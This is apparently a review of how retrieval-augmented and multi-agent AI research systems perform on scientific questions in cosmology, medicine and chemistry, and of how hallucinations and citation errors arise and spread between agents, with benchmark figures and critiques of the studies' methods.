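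Xu and colleagues compared Bolliet's marks with those of two LLM judges, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that the OpenAI judge scored systems 2 to 8 points lower than Bolliet, and the Gemini judge 5 to 15 points higher. For example, the Gemini judge gave the modified PaperQA2 81.9% instead of 73.3%, and Gemini without retrieval 27.6% instead of 16.2%. Its scores for the top systems, 88.6% to 91.4%, were closer to Bolliet's. The OpenAI judge gave the top systems 80.0% to 84.8%.

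The Gemini judge's instructions may explain some of its generosity. Bolliet marked an answer wrong if it left out any core concept. The judges' instructions were to fail an answer only if it contradicted the reference answer or got the main concepts wrong, which is a more lenient standard for incomplete answers.

The three judges can clearly tell a working system from a failing one, but their correlations above 0.99 with Bolliet's scores are poor evidence that they can choose between two good ones. Xu and colleagues needed the judges for that choice, and consider them a robust substitute for a person because of these correlations. Two of the nine systems scored below 20% and the other seven above 70%, so any judge that reproduced this gap would have a high correlation. Even a judge that gave the top seven systems Bolliet's scores in reverse order would have a correlation of about 0.95.

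### Medicine

In cosmology, retrieval greatly improved the answers of a model that knew few of them on its own, but the results in medicine are very different. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts followed the evidence from the search to the finished answer and made 80,482 judgments. SourceCheckup tested only whether sources supported what models wrote.

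The researchers took 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used expert answers to draw up 1,924 statements that a good set of answers would have to contain. GPT-4o and the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages.

Only 21.8% of the passages the search retrieved contained any of the required information, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required statements. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were relevant. GPT-4o failed to cite about half of the relevant passages, and Llama failed to cite almost three quarters.

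With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The answers also became slightly less complete. GPT-4o's drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so these declines alone don't prove that retrieval does harm.

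The details are more convincing because they show how retrieval could cause harm. When the search found the evidence for a required statement and GPT-4o cited it, the model included the statement 66.8% of the time, up from 63.7% without retrieval. When the search missed the evidence, Llama included the statement 39.4% of the time, down from 46.7% without retrieval. The models seem to have left out statements they would otherwise have included because the passages didn't mention them. They also used irrelevant material. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages on the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer.

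A later revision of the study tested more models on much larger sets of questions. With ordinary retrieval, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 3.9) on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks, and by 5.0 points on 1,278 difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. Six of the nine models did worse on the benchmarks with retrieval than without it.

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search by having the model reason about the question first and by training a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. This version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models. Compared with no retrieval, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 6.6 points on the benchmarks and 5.0 on the *JAMA* cases, but it did not help the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.4 still scored one point lower than it did without retrieval on both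 tests, though the difference on the benchmarks could be due to chance.

The repairs also had limits. Reasoning before searching can send the search in the wrong direction. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a disease spread by ticks, but the model initially suspected a parvovirus, searched for evidence about that, and never found the passages on the right disease. With or without retrieval, the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of 40 dermatology cases reviewed by clinicians.

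These results don't mean that doctors should turn retrieval off, because exam questions and published cases mostly test established knowledge, which a strong model has already learned. Kim and colleagues point out that the best reasons for using retrieval in medicine are new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records, which these benchmarks rarely include. Their results do show the need to test a medical system against the same model without retrieval before assuming that retrieval helps.

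### Chemistry

There is less evidence for chemistry. Xu and colleagues mention ChemRAG, a toolkit for testing retrieval on chemistry questions. Laurent and colleagues list two more benchmarks: ChemBench, which covers general chemical ability, and RxnBench, which tests whether models understand the reactions described in papers. A good score on ChemBench or RxnBench wouldn't show that a system can find the right paper.

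White and colleagues report that the high-effort version of PaperQA3 was the strongest system they tested on the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. This is only indirect evidence about literature search because, as they note, these exam-style questions only sometimes require a scientific source. A high score may therefore reflect the model's reasoning more than its search.

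Chemistry may be especially hard for systems that search only text, because chemists usually present molecules and reactions as drawings. The low scores on figures in biology suggest that systems will struggle with these drawings too. A system might retrieve the right paper on a new insecticide but be unable to report the compound's structure.

### Why the scores differ

The most useful comparisons are those in which the same model answered the same questions with and without retrieval:

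| Questions | Model | Change with retrieval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 105 on five cosmology papers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +69 to +71 |
| 91 from LitQA2, without answer options | GPT-5.4 | +61 |
| 100 computer science reviews | GPT-4o | +13 |
| 2,374 from medical benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | −2.6 |
| 1,278 *JAMA* cases | GPT-5.4 | −5.0 |

The two-sentence limit on Gemini's answers without retrieval makes the cosmology figure somewhat too high, and the computer science scores are marks out of 100, not shares of correct answers. Even so, the order makes sense. Retrieval helps most when the answer is a detail from a particular paper, which the model is unlikely to remember. It helps less with a broad review, much of which the model can write from memory. When the model can already answer most of the questions, retrieval has more opportunities to introduce errors than to correct them. The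 subject may matter much less than the type of question. Questions about obscure findings in medical papers would probably give results similar to LitQA2's, and a cosmology exam would probably give results similar to a medical exam's.

Retrieval also fails to help when the answer isn't in the literature. *EMBL AI Librarian* tested GPT-5.4 on questions that require looking up entries in biological databases, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%, when it could search papers.

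The effect of collection size is harder to isolate, because no two of these tests used the same questions with collections of different sizes. Small collections do make the search easier. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), PaperQA2 searched a collection of the papers LitQA2's questions came from, and this greatly raised models' scores. Running the cosmology questions over all published astrophysics, with the papers' names removed, would be a much better guide to what a working scientist should expect.

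Retrieval affects newer models differently from older ones, both in how they behave and in how much their accuracy improves. On four sets of laboratory biology questions in *EMBL AI Librarian*, GPT-4o answered 65% of the questions with retrieval and 70% without it. It was right more often when it did answer, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5.4 answered 93% of the questions with retrieval and 86% without it, and was right just as often when it answered. Its overall accuracy therefore rose from 50.5% to 54.6%, compared with 73.2% for human experts. Much of the published evidence uses GPT-4o and may therefore be a poor guide to how retrieval affects current models.

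Grading can change scores as much as any of these factors. When Laurent and colleagues replaced multiple-choice questions with written answers and more realistic tasks, the same models' accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. A laboratory choosing a system would learn more from fifty of its own questions, marked by two people who don't know which system wrote each answer, than from any of these published scores.

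## How several agents share what they retrieve

In most of the systems described so far, a single agent or a fixed sequence of steps handles the whole question. Deep research and automated research systems often divide the work among several agents. A finding that one agent retrieves then has to reach the agent that writes the answer, along with its source and the conditions under which it holds.

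### Why research systems divide the work

Several agents can search at once. If the ecologist wants a review of how neonicotinoids affect bees, one agent can look for studies of honeybees while others cover bumblebees and solitary bees. Kosmos, an automated research system from Edison Scientific, runs up to ten tasks in each round of work. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run includes 36 literature searches and 166 data analyses, and covers about 1,500 papers.

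At 50,000 characters per paper, 1,500 papers come to about 75 million characters, which is more than any current model could take in. The longest inputs that Banerjee and colleagues tested had a million characters. Agents also tend to lose track of the objective as a run gets longer. Dividing the papers among 36 searches leaves about 42 for each, and each search passes on only a summary.

Developers can also give each agent a specialised role. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) describes CosmoEvolve, a cosmology system in which a "principal investigator" agent receives a summary of the laboratory's progress and decides whether to hold a meeting or assign a task. "Student" agents do the scientific work and can delegate data exploration, planning or coding to their own subagents. Separate roles can also save money, because developers can use a cheap model for reading and an expensive one for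 writing.

Some evidence suggests that specialist agents help. *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2025) tested an agent dedicated to camb, a software library for cosmological calculations, on 14 problems with ten attempts at each. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and did much better than three general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The gain presumably comes from the information about camb in the specialist's input, which a single agent could also receive.

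Once the work is divided, developers have to decide what the agents share. Five arrangements are in use:

| Arrangement | Examples | What the agents share | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes passed upward | AI-Q, MS-Agent | Summaries and notes | Each agent rewrites what it receives |
| Common index | cmbagent, SQuAI | Passages from the original papers | Nobody during the work |
| Lasting record | Kosmos | Summaries of completed tasks | The system, after each round |
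| Published papers | AgentRxiv | Finished papers by other agents | Any agent can add a paper |
| Debate | MADAM-RAG | Answers and explanations | Each agent can revise its own answer |

### Notes passed upward

Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent were the top two open deep research systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. In both, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the condensed pages, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Each researcher works from its own search results and doesn't read the others' notes.

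According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* reports that the planner and orchestrator run on GPT-5.2, while the researchers run on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B. For each query, a commercial search service gives the researcher the content of three pages and a short answer summarising all three. The researcher's note has numbered citations, with excerpts from the cited pages at the end. The orchestrator receives the notes and the plan, and can also request a list of every source's title and web address.

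Suppose one page reports that honeybees fed the highest of three doses of imidacloprid made 33% fewer foraging trips (95% interval 15% to 51%), and that the lower doses had no detectable effect. The other two pages are about bumblebees. The search service's short answer might be that imidacloprid reduces foraging in bees by about a third. This omits the dose, the species and the interval, although the researcher can still find them in the page content.

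A careful researcher agent might write "Imidacloprid at a high dose reduced honeybee foraging by 33% [2]", which is accurate but omits the interval and the negative result at lower doses. The orchestrator, which has to fit dozens of notes into one report, might then write that neonicotinoids cut honeybee foraging by a third. Each version is close to the one before it, but the last implies that any dose of any neonicotinoid has a large and precisely known effect. The excerpts attached to the note may supply the missing details, but only if the researcher's search returned that part of the page and the orchestrator uses it.

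An orchestrator can also drop the citation at the same step. For one AI-Q report, a researcher wrote in a note that the investment company Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings regardless of price, and cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The orchestrator paraphrased the sentence and left out the citation. The list of sources contains only titles and addresses, so an orchestrator could also cite a page because its title sounds right.

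MS-Agent keeps more structured records. Its searcher, the very small model GPT-5 nano, summarises each page separately, so it can't blend the honeybee study with the bumblebee ones. But it receives at most 50,000 characters of a page and would miss a table of results by dose that came later. A researcher running on GPT-5 mini turns the summaries and excerpts into evidence notes. Each note has an ID, a list of sources rated for quality, and a field for contradicting evidence, where the researcher could record that the lower doses had no effect. When sources disagree, the system can also describe the conflict and how it was resolved. A reporter agent drafts the report one chapter at a time, and the orchestrator edits the draft.

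The codes show where a claim came from only if an agent converts them back into sources. Each note lists its sources for the note as a whole, so if it draws on three pages, a reader can't tell from the note which one gave the 33%. The reporter cites the note's code, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace it with web addresses. Sometimes it doesn't, and the finished report cites a code such as "02e74b", which means nothing to the ecologist.

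### A common index

If every agent can search the original papers, no agent has to rely on another's paraphrase. Xu and colleagues ran their cosmology test to choose such a search component for cmbagent, the system with the camb specialist. They split the test's five papers into pieces of up to 5,000 tokens, each overlapping the next by 250, and most configurations searched all the pieces for every question. Agents that plan a calculation, write code or interpret a result could all query the same index.

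In an index like this, the honeybee result keeps its original wording, including the interval, and the software can store the paper's title with each piece. A 5,000-token piece is roughly 14 times as long as one of OpenScholar's passages, so the result and the dose are likely to be in the same piece. If they aren't, the overlap helps only when the dose appears within 250 tokens of the cut. Otherwise, an agent that asks about foraging may retrieve the 33% figure without the dose, and one that asks about doses may retrieve the methods section without the result.

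A shared index also doesn't record what the agents learn. If one agent works out that an effect appeared only at the highest dose, another agent that searches the index later gets the same passages and may miss the point. Once an agent summarizes the finding in a message or report, it is subject to the same losses as in AI-Q.

SQuAI, a question-answering system from TU Dresden, puts four agents to work on an index of more than 2.3 million arXiv papers. Besrour, He and colleagues (2025), in *SQuAI*, describe the process. One agent splits the question into simpler ones, and the system searches for each of these separately by keyword and by meaning. A second agent takes the retrieved papers one at a time and drafts an answer from each, together with the evidence for it. A third judges whether each paper is relevant. Its score for a paper is

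log p("Yes") − log p("No")

where p is the probability that the model gives to each reply when asked whether the paper is relevant. The system keeps papers that score no lower than half a standard deviation below the average for that question, so the cut-off adapts to the quality of the results. The last agent writes the full answer, with citations and the sentences that support them.

The dose in the honeybee finding could be missing from the start, because the index consists mainly of abstracts, which may omit it. The last agent can recover the dose if it receives the full text, but not in the version of SQuAI that uses only abstracts. The judge would not catch the omission, because it checks whether a paper is relevant, not whether the draft answer keeps the paper's conditions.

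Besrour and colleagues compared SQuAI with a standard single-model RAG system. An LLM judge rated answers on relevance to the question, use of relevant evidence and faithfulness to that evidence. SQuAI's average across the three ratings was higher on all three question sets, by up to 0.088 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Little of this gain came from faithfulness, which was already above 0.95 for the standard system. On 478 questions about finding computer science papers, the abstract version raised the evidence rating from 0.513 to 0.739, while faithfulness fell from 0.983 to 0.966. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having four agents rather than from splitting the question and filtering the papers, which one model could do in sequence.

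### A shared database for particle physics

A shared index can hold numbers as well as text. *From Experimental Limits to Physical Insight* (Cakir and Yerlikaya, 2026) describes HEP-CoPilot, which combines the text of particle physics papers with data from HEPData, a public archive of the measurements behind published plots. Separate agents handle text, tables, figures, equations and terminology. Other agents combine the evidence, redraw plots and check the answer against the data before the system returns it. The system gets its numbers from data files, so it doesn't have to read them off a graph.

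Readers still need to know the conditions attached to each number. In one of the paper's examples, HEP-CoPilot retrieved an upper limit of about 0.906 picobarns, at 95% confidence, on the cross-section of the top squark, a hypothetical particle, at a mass of 800 GeV. The cross-section measures how often collisions produce the particle. Theory predicts 0.0326 picobarns, which is below the limit, so the experiment doesn't rule out the particle at that mass. But in answering another question, the system labels the same set of limits as applying to the cross-section multiplied by the branching ratio, the share of the particles that decay in a particular way.

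The difference doesn't matter in this case. A branching ratio can't exceed one, so including it could only lower a prediction that is already 28 times smaller than the limit. If the prediction were close to the limit, leaving out the ratio could make a particle seem ruled out when it wasn't. A shared database can store a number to three decimal places without ensuring that the agents using it treat it as the same quantity.

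Cakir and Yerlikaya tested HEP-CoPilot on ten questions about three papers from CMS, one of the large experiments at CERN. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged its answers against their own, which they wrote from PDFs of the papers. Cakir and Yerlikaya report that HEP-CoPilot consistently scored higher, but they give no scores. Its agents also had the HEPData files, which the models working from PDFs lacked, so the extra data could account for the whole advantage.

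### A lasting record

Kosmos lets its agents build on one another's findings through what its developers call a structured world model. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, agents search the literature and analyse the data in parallel. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to the world model, which it then queries to choose the next tasks. A run can last 12 hours, and the scientist can't intervene until it ends.

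In one Kosmos run, the next step depended on the literature search and the data analysis sharing their results. Kosmos was looking for reasons why neurons in one region of the mouse brain are especially vulnerable to ageing. A data analysis found that the gene Atp10a was more active there than in hardier neurons. A literature search then identified the gene's product as a flippase, a protein that helps maintain the cell membrane. Later analyses found that the gene's activity fell with age and checked whether other flippases made up for the loss. Activity had fallen in nine of those as well, so Kosmos proposed that the damaged membranes mark the neurons for removal by immune cells.

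Every statement in Kosmos's final report cites a paper or a notebook, a file containing the code and its output. This makes sources easier to trace than in a chain of notes, at least in principle. However, the agents that plan later cycles work from summaries. If the summary of the honeybee study omits the dose, Kosmos may spend several cycles looking for the effect in data on bees with low exposure. The ecologist could discover the mistake by following a citation, but only after the run.

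Mitchener and colleagues asked seven academic groups to estimate how long their own researchers would have taken to reach Kosmos's findings. The average for a 20-cycle run was 6.1 months, roughly twice the estimate after five cycles. The number of findings the groups considered valuable also rose as runs continued, so later cycles evidently still produced something useful, as one would hope with a shared record. But these figures compare shorter and longer runs of the same system, and measuring how much the world model contributed would require a comparison with a version of Kosmos that lacks it.

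### Agents publishing papers for other agents

AgentRxiv is a preprint server for AI agents. Each "laboratory" that uses it is a team of agents with roles such as doctoral student, engineer and professor. The team reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper. The server extracts the text of each uploaded paper and makes it searchable by meaning, so other laboratories can retrieve it immediately. To improve on an earlier result, a laboratory writes a new paper.

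A paper gives readers more context than a note does, and its title and text stay fixed. But readers don't get the code and logs behind the results unless the paper includes them, and a paper written by agents may report a result that no experiment produced.

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, measured the benefit of sharing more directly than the other studies did. They asked laboratories running on OpenAI's o3-mini to find prompting techniques that would help a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. Each laboratory wrote 40 papers. Before writing each one, it normally reviewed five papers from AgentRxiv and five by human researchers.

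| Arrangement | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no special technique | 70.2% |
| One laboratory, no access to earlier agent papers | 73.8% |
| One laboratory, access to its own earlier papers | 78.2% |
| Three more laboratories like this, average | 77.4% |
| Three laboratories sharing papers, average | 78.7% |
| Three laboratories sharing papers, best | 79.8% |

Access to earlier papers raised the best result by 4.4 percentage points, or 22 of the 500 problems. Without it, the laboratory made little progress after about ten papers. Each score is the best of many attempts on the same problems, so luck inflates all of them, but both versions followed the same procedure. The best technique also raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on other tests, for example from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions, so the improvement wasn't only luck. The laboratory was reading its own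 papers, however, so this is a benefit of memory.

The benefit of collaboration was smaller. Schmidgall and Moor emphasise that the best of the three sharing laboratories reached 79.8%, against 78.2% for the first laboratory on its own. But the three sharing laboratories made 120 attempts in total and cost $280, while the single laboratory made 40 and cost $92. It is fairer to compare averages, which were 78.7% for three laboratories that shared papers and 77.4% for three that worked alone. That is a difference of six or seven problems, and with three laboratories on each side it could easily be chance.

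Sharing saved time. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the first laboratory needed 23. If each laboratory wrote seven papers, the group wrote about 21 in total, so it did almost as much work as the first laboratory. Some of the group's work was redundant because laboratories sometimes tested similar ideas at the same time.

Prompting techniques are also unusually easy to share, because another laboratory can test one on the same problems within hours, which isn't possible with a finding about bees. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) describes ASCollab, which uses a similar archive for more open-ended research. ASCollab adds a register of each agent's expertise and has agents review one another's findings.

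### Agents that debate different documents

Unlike the other arrangements, in which agents share what they find, MADAM-RAG keeps its agents apart at first. It gives each retrieved document to a separate copy of the same model, which answers the question from that document alone. An aggregator agent then combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The document agents receive the combined answer and the explanation, and can defend or revise their own answers. The process ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

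*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third contains the false date 1998. A good answer gives the first two dates, with the person each belongs to, and leaves out the false one. A model that receives all the documents together may overlook the professor if most of them are about the basketball player. If a separate agent reads each document, the professor's date is at least among the answers the aggregator considers.

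The researchers tested three models on three sets of questions. FaithEval contains false information, AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and RAMDocs, which they built, has both problems and also includes irrelevant documents. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one. In each pair below, the first figure is the percentage correct when one model received all the documents in a single prompt, and the second is for MADAM-RAG.

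| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG did better in all nine comparisons. Its gains were 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, the most realistic of the three datasets. Llama's gain on RAMDocs was nine of 500 questions. GPT-4o mini was probably tested on fewer questions than the other models, because it scored 2.5% on RAMDocs without any documents, which would be 12.5 questions out of 500.

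Debate accounts for only part of the improvement. For Llama on FaithEval, the extra rounds added 5.3 points. The other 10.5 came from the first round, in which the agents answered separately and the aggregator combined their answers. A developer could therefore get about two thirds of the benefit without debate, and with far fewer calls to the model. A RAMDocs question has between five and six documents on average, so three full rounds take about 20 calls.

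Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two correct answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents supporting the same false answer. MADAM-RAG was more accurate than the other methods at every level, but its accuracy also fell as false documents were added. Three agents with the same false claim can outnumber one with a correct answer, just as several papers that repeat a mistake can outnumber the study that corrects it.

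These were general-knowledge questions, and the false documents were made by replacing a correct name or date. Conflicts between scientific studies are seldom that simple. For example, two agents can correctly report conflicting bee studies that used different doses. The aggregator receives only the agents' answers, not the documents, so it has the doses only if the agents include them.

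## How errors arise and spread between agents

A finding can go wrong each time one agent passes it to another. Suppose the honeybee result goes from a web page to a search summary, then to a researcher's note, a draft chapter and the final report. If each of these four handovers keeps the claim intact with probability 0.95, it reaches the report intact with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. To raise that to 95%, each handover would have to preserve about 98.7% of claims.

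This calculation assumes that all handovers are equally reliable, that their errors are independent, that no later agent repairs a damaged claim, and that all claims are equally fragile. Some claims are probably more fragile than others. If half the claims always stay intact and the other half have a 0.9 probability of staying intact at each handover, about 83% arrive intact overall, but only 66% of the fragile ones do. The fragile claims are likely to be the ones with doses, intervals and conditions attached, which the ecologist most needs.

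### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Comparing a finished report with its sources can show that a claim lacks support, but not which agent is responsible. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (August 2026) compared each agent's sentences with the input that agent had received. They tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which ranked third among open systems on DeepResearch Bench. They ran 20 tasks from that benchmark and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task, for a total of about 200 per agent.

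The test treats an agent's inputs as correct, so inherited errors don't count against the agent. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, discards sentences that need no citation, such as transitions, and then puts each remaining sentence through four checks. Suppose the orchestrator has a note reading "Imidacloprid at a high dose reduced honeybee foraging by 33% [2]".

1. The judge copies out every part of the inputs that supports the sentence. If these parts don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. An orchestrator that changed 33% to 50% would fail here.
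2. The judge sets aside any supporting text that had no citation. If the rest is no longer enough, the error is "uncited input reliance". This would happen if the orchestrator repeated a remark that the researcher had added without a source.
3. If the sentence has no citation of its own, the error is "uncited output". The orchestrator might copy the 33% correctly but leave out the "[2]".
4. The judge keeps only the supporting text whose citations all appear with the sentence. If that isn't enough, the error is "insufficient citations". The orchestrator might add the exact dose from source 3 but cite only source 2.

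A sentence labeled a hallucination in this test may still be true, because the label means only that the agent's inputs didn't support it. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator added details about Japanese consumers and food safety that were not in its inputs, but the page it cited discussed some of them. The page may have been in the model's training data.

The test can also miss an omitted condition. If a researcher leaves out the finding that lower doses had no effect, the shortened claim still has support and passes. Under one of the judge's prompts, a sentence counts as fully supported when "most information" in it has support, so a small distortion could also pass.

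To validate the judge, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q, with two people labeling each sentence and a third settling disagreements. The judge's labels matched the students' 76% of the time (a kappa of 0.62). This is reasonable agreement for a choice among six labels, but with only 50 sentences, the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%. Nobody checked the judge's labels for the other two systems.

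### Which agents make the most mistakes

The agents' error rates varied enormously:

| System | Agent and its output | Outputs with a mistake | Mistakes that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Search service, excerpts from one page | 3.8% | n/a |
| AI-Q | Search service, summary of several pages | 62.0% | n/a |
| AI-Q | Researcher, notes | 70.8% | 79% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator, final report | 30.9% | 31% |
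| MS-Agent | Searcher, excerpts from one page | 6.4% | n/a |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | 0.9% | n/a |
| MS-Agent | Researcher, notes | 46.6% | 92% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, draft chapters | 61.6% | 78% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator, final report | 16.8% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summary of one page | 14.9% | most |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher, notes | 50.0% | most |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator, final report | 92.5% | most |

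Agents that worked on a single document did best, with error rates under 7% in AI-Q and MS-Agent. Rates were much higher for most agents that combined several documents or notes, especially AI-Q's researcher. By these figures, about 56% of its sentences contained something its inputs didn't support.

The choice of model also matters. TrajectoryKit and MS-Agent both summarise one page at a time, but TrajectoryKit's small open model, gpt-oss-20b, made mistakes about 16 times as often as GPT-5 nano did in MS-Agent. The orchestrators of AI-Q and MS-Agent hallucinated much less than the agents below them, but they also ran on stronger models. TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and its orchestrator hallucinated heavily. Hirsch and colleagues therefore suspect that the model matters more than an agent's place in the chain, though they acknowledge that they didn't test this by swapping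 models between roles.

### Which mistakes reach the report

Much of what an agent writes never reaches the final report. To find the errors that did, the researchers started with report sentences that needed a citation and lacked full support. They first checked whether the orchestrator had used its inputs correctly. If it had, they checked the agent that had supplied the information, and continued backward until they found an error or reached an original document.

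Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the traced errors began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher.

Most of AI-Q's errors were lost or incomplete citations, and only about 31% were hallucinations. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 41% failed the recall test, but if the traced errors are typical, roughly 13% contained a hallucination. In MS-Agent, about 11% of the errors were hallucinations, and almost all of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, some of which came from leftover note codes.

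TrajectoryKit's reports were much worse. Hallucinations accounted for 95% of their errors, often because the orchestrator invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. A low recall score can therefore reflect either missing citations or invented facts, depending on the system.

The 84.7% figure probably overstates the orchestrator's responsibility, because the tracing stops at the first error it finds. If AI-Q's researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, only the orchestrator's error counts. Fixing the orchestrator would expose the researcher's error without removing it.

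Some fabricated claims passed through later agents unchanged or became harder to detect. In one AI-Q run, the search service's summary included a claim, found in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into joint databases. The researcher agent repeated the claim and cited real articles. The final report then described plans to put the data into shared databases and cited three real articles.

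In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for resizing a group of servers on a schedule, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator turned this into a general recommendation, keeping the citation but dropping the commands. As a result, readers of the report couldn't discover the error by looking up the commands.

A system's later actions can also build on content it invented earlier, which *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls "propagation hallucination". If a system invents an effect and then runs searches based on it, every paper it finds could be real and accurately summarised, but the whole line of research would still rest on an effect that nobody observed.

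### Two simple remedies

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. The first added an instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The second removed the notes written by the researcher agent, which was AI-Q's least reliable agent, and gave the orchestrator only the excerpts from cited pages that had been attached to those notes. These excerpts were AI-Q's most reliable material.

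| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Told to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Each change raised recall by about five percentage points and barely affected the benchmark's score for report quality. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the gains could be partly chance. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, since all three versions had the same tasks, but the paper doesn't give one. The researchers also didn't test the two changes together.

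The instruction seems to have improved citations without reducing hallucination. Uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, while hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40% of a smaller total. If the number of errors fell in line with recall, the orchestrator produced about nine hallucinations per 100 sentences needing a citation both before and after the change. The researcher's share of the report's errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as expected if the orchestrator's mistakes had been hiding some of the researcher's.

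Passing on excerpts removes one paraphrasing step, but the orchestrator then has to do more of the combining of sources, and most agents that did this work made many mistakes. AI-Q's orchestrator runs on a strong model, so the change might not help a system with a weaker one.

### When agents rewrite one another's answers

Later agents can also correct errors, but the handover calculation doesn't include this. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 500 chains of two or three models. The first model answered a question on one of ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes or the Roman Empire. Each later model received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version of the answer.

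Software split each answer into claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on a list of reference facts and an LLM judge's assessment. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769.

An analysis of individual claims helps explain why both fell. Across all the handovers, 35.2% of the tracked claims were hallucinations that the next model corrected, and 19.4% were hallucinations that it weakened. Another 21.3% were hallucinations that persisted, and 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse. True claims that the models distorted or needlessly removed made up 3.8%. The models deleted another 11.4% of claims outright, so part of the improvement came from making fewer claims.

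The main experiment also seems to have used the models in a fixed order. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers, 0.4176, exactly matches the average for the first position, and Llama 3 70B's matches the average for the third. The fall could therefore reflect the change of model as much as the benefit of rewriting. In a smaller comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last, compared with about 0.42 when it came first, so rewriting may account for a little over half of the total fall and the choice of the last model for the rest.

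For scientific work, the more useful comparison is with a single model that retrieves documents, which scored higher than the full chain on both hallucination (0.352) and accuracy (0.815). (Another table in the paper gives 0.333 and 0.798 for what appears to be the same system.) A developer who wants accurate answers would do better to add retrieval than to add two more models.

The chains resemble scientific work only loosely. Several topics were scientific, but the questions were general enough for a model to answer from its training. The models in the chain didn't search for papers or need to preserve citations. A later model can recognise a common error about photosynthesis because its training covered the right answer, but it would have much more trouble recognising that an earlier agent had misquoted the dose in a recent bee study.

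### When several agents make the same mistake

Instead of rewriting one answer, several agents can answer separately and vote. Suppose three agents each decide whether a field trial found an effect on foraging, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. But if all three rely on one source that misleads them 10% of the time, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

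Both figures assume a yes-or-no question, where agents who are wrong always agree. With more possible answers, independent errors would often differ and the vote would be more accurate. Most real systems probably fall between the two cases. If half of each agent's 10% error rate comes from a shared source and half is independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

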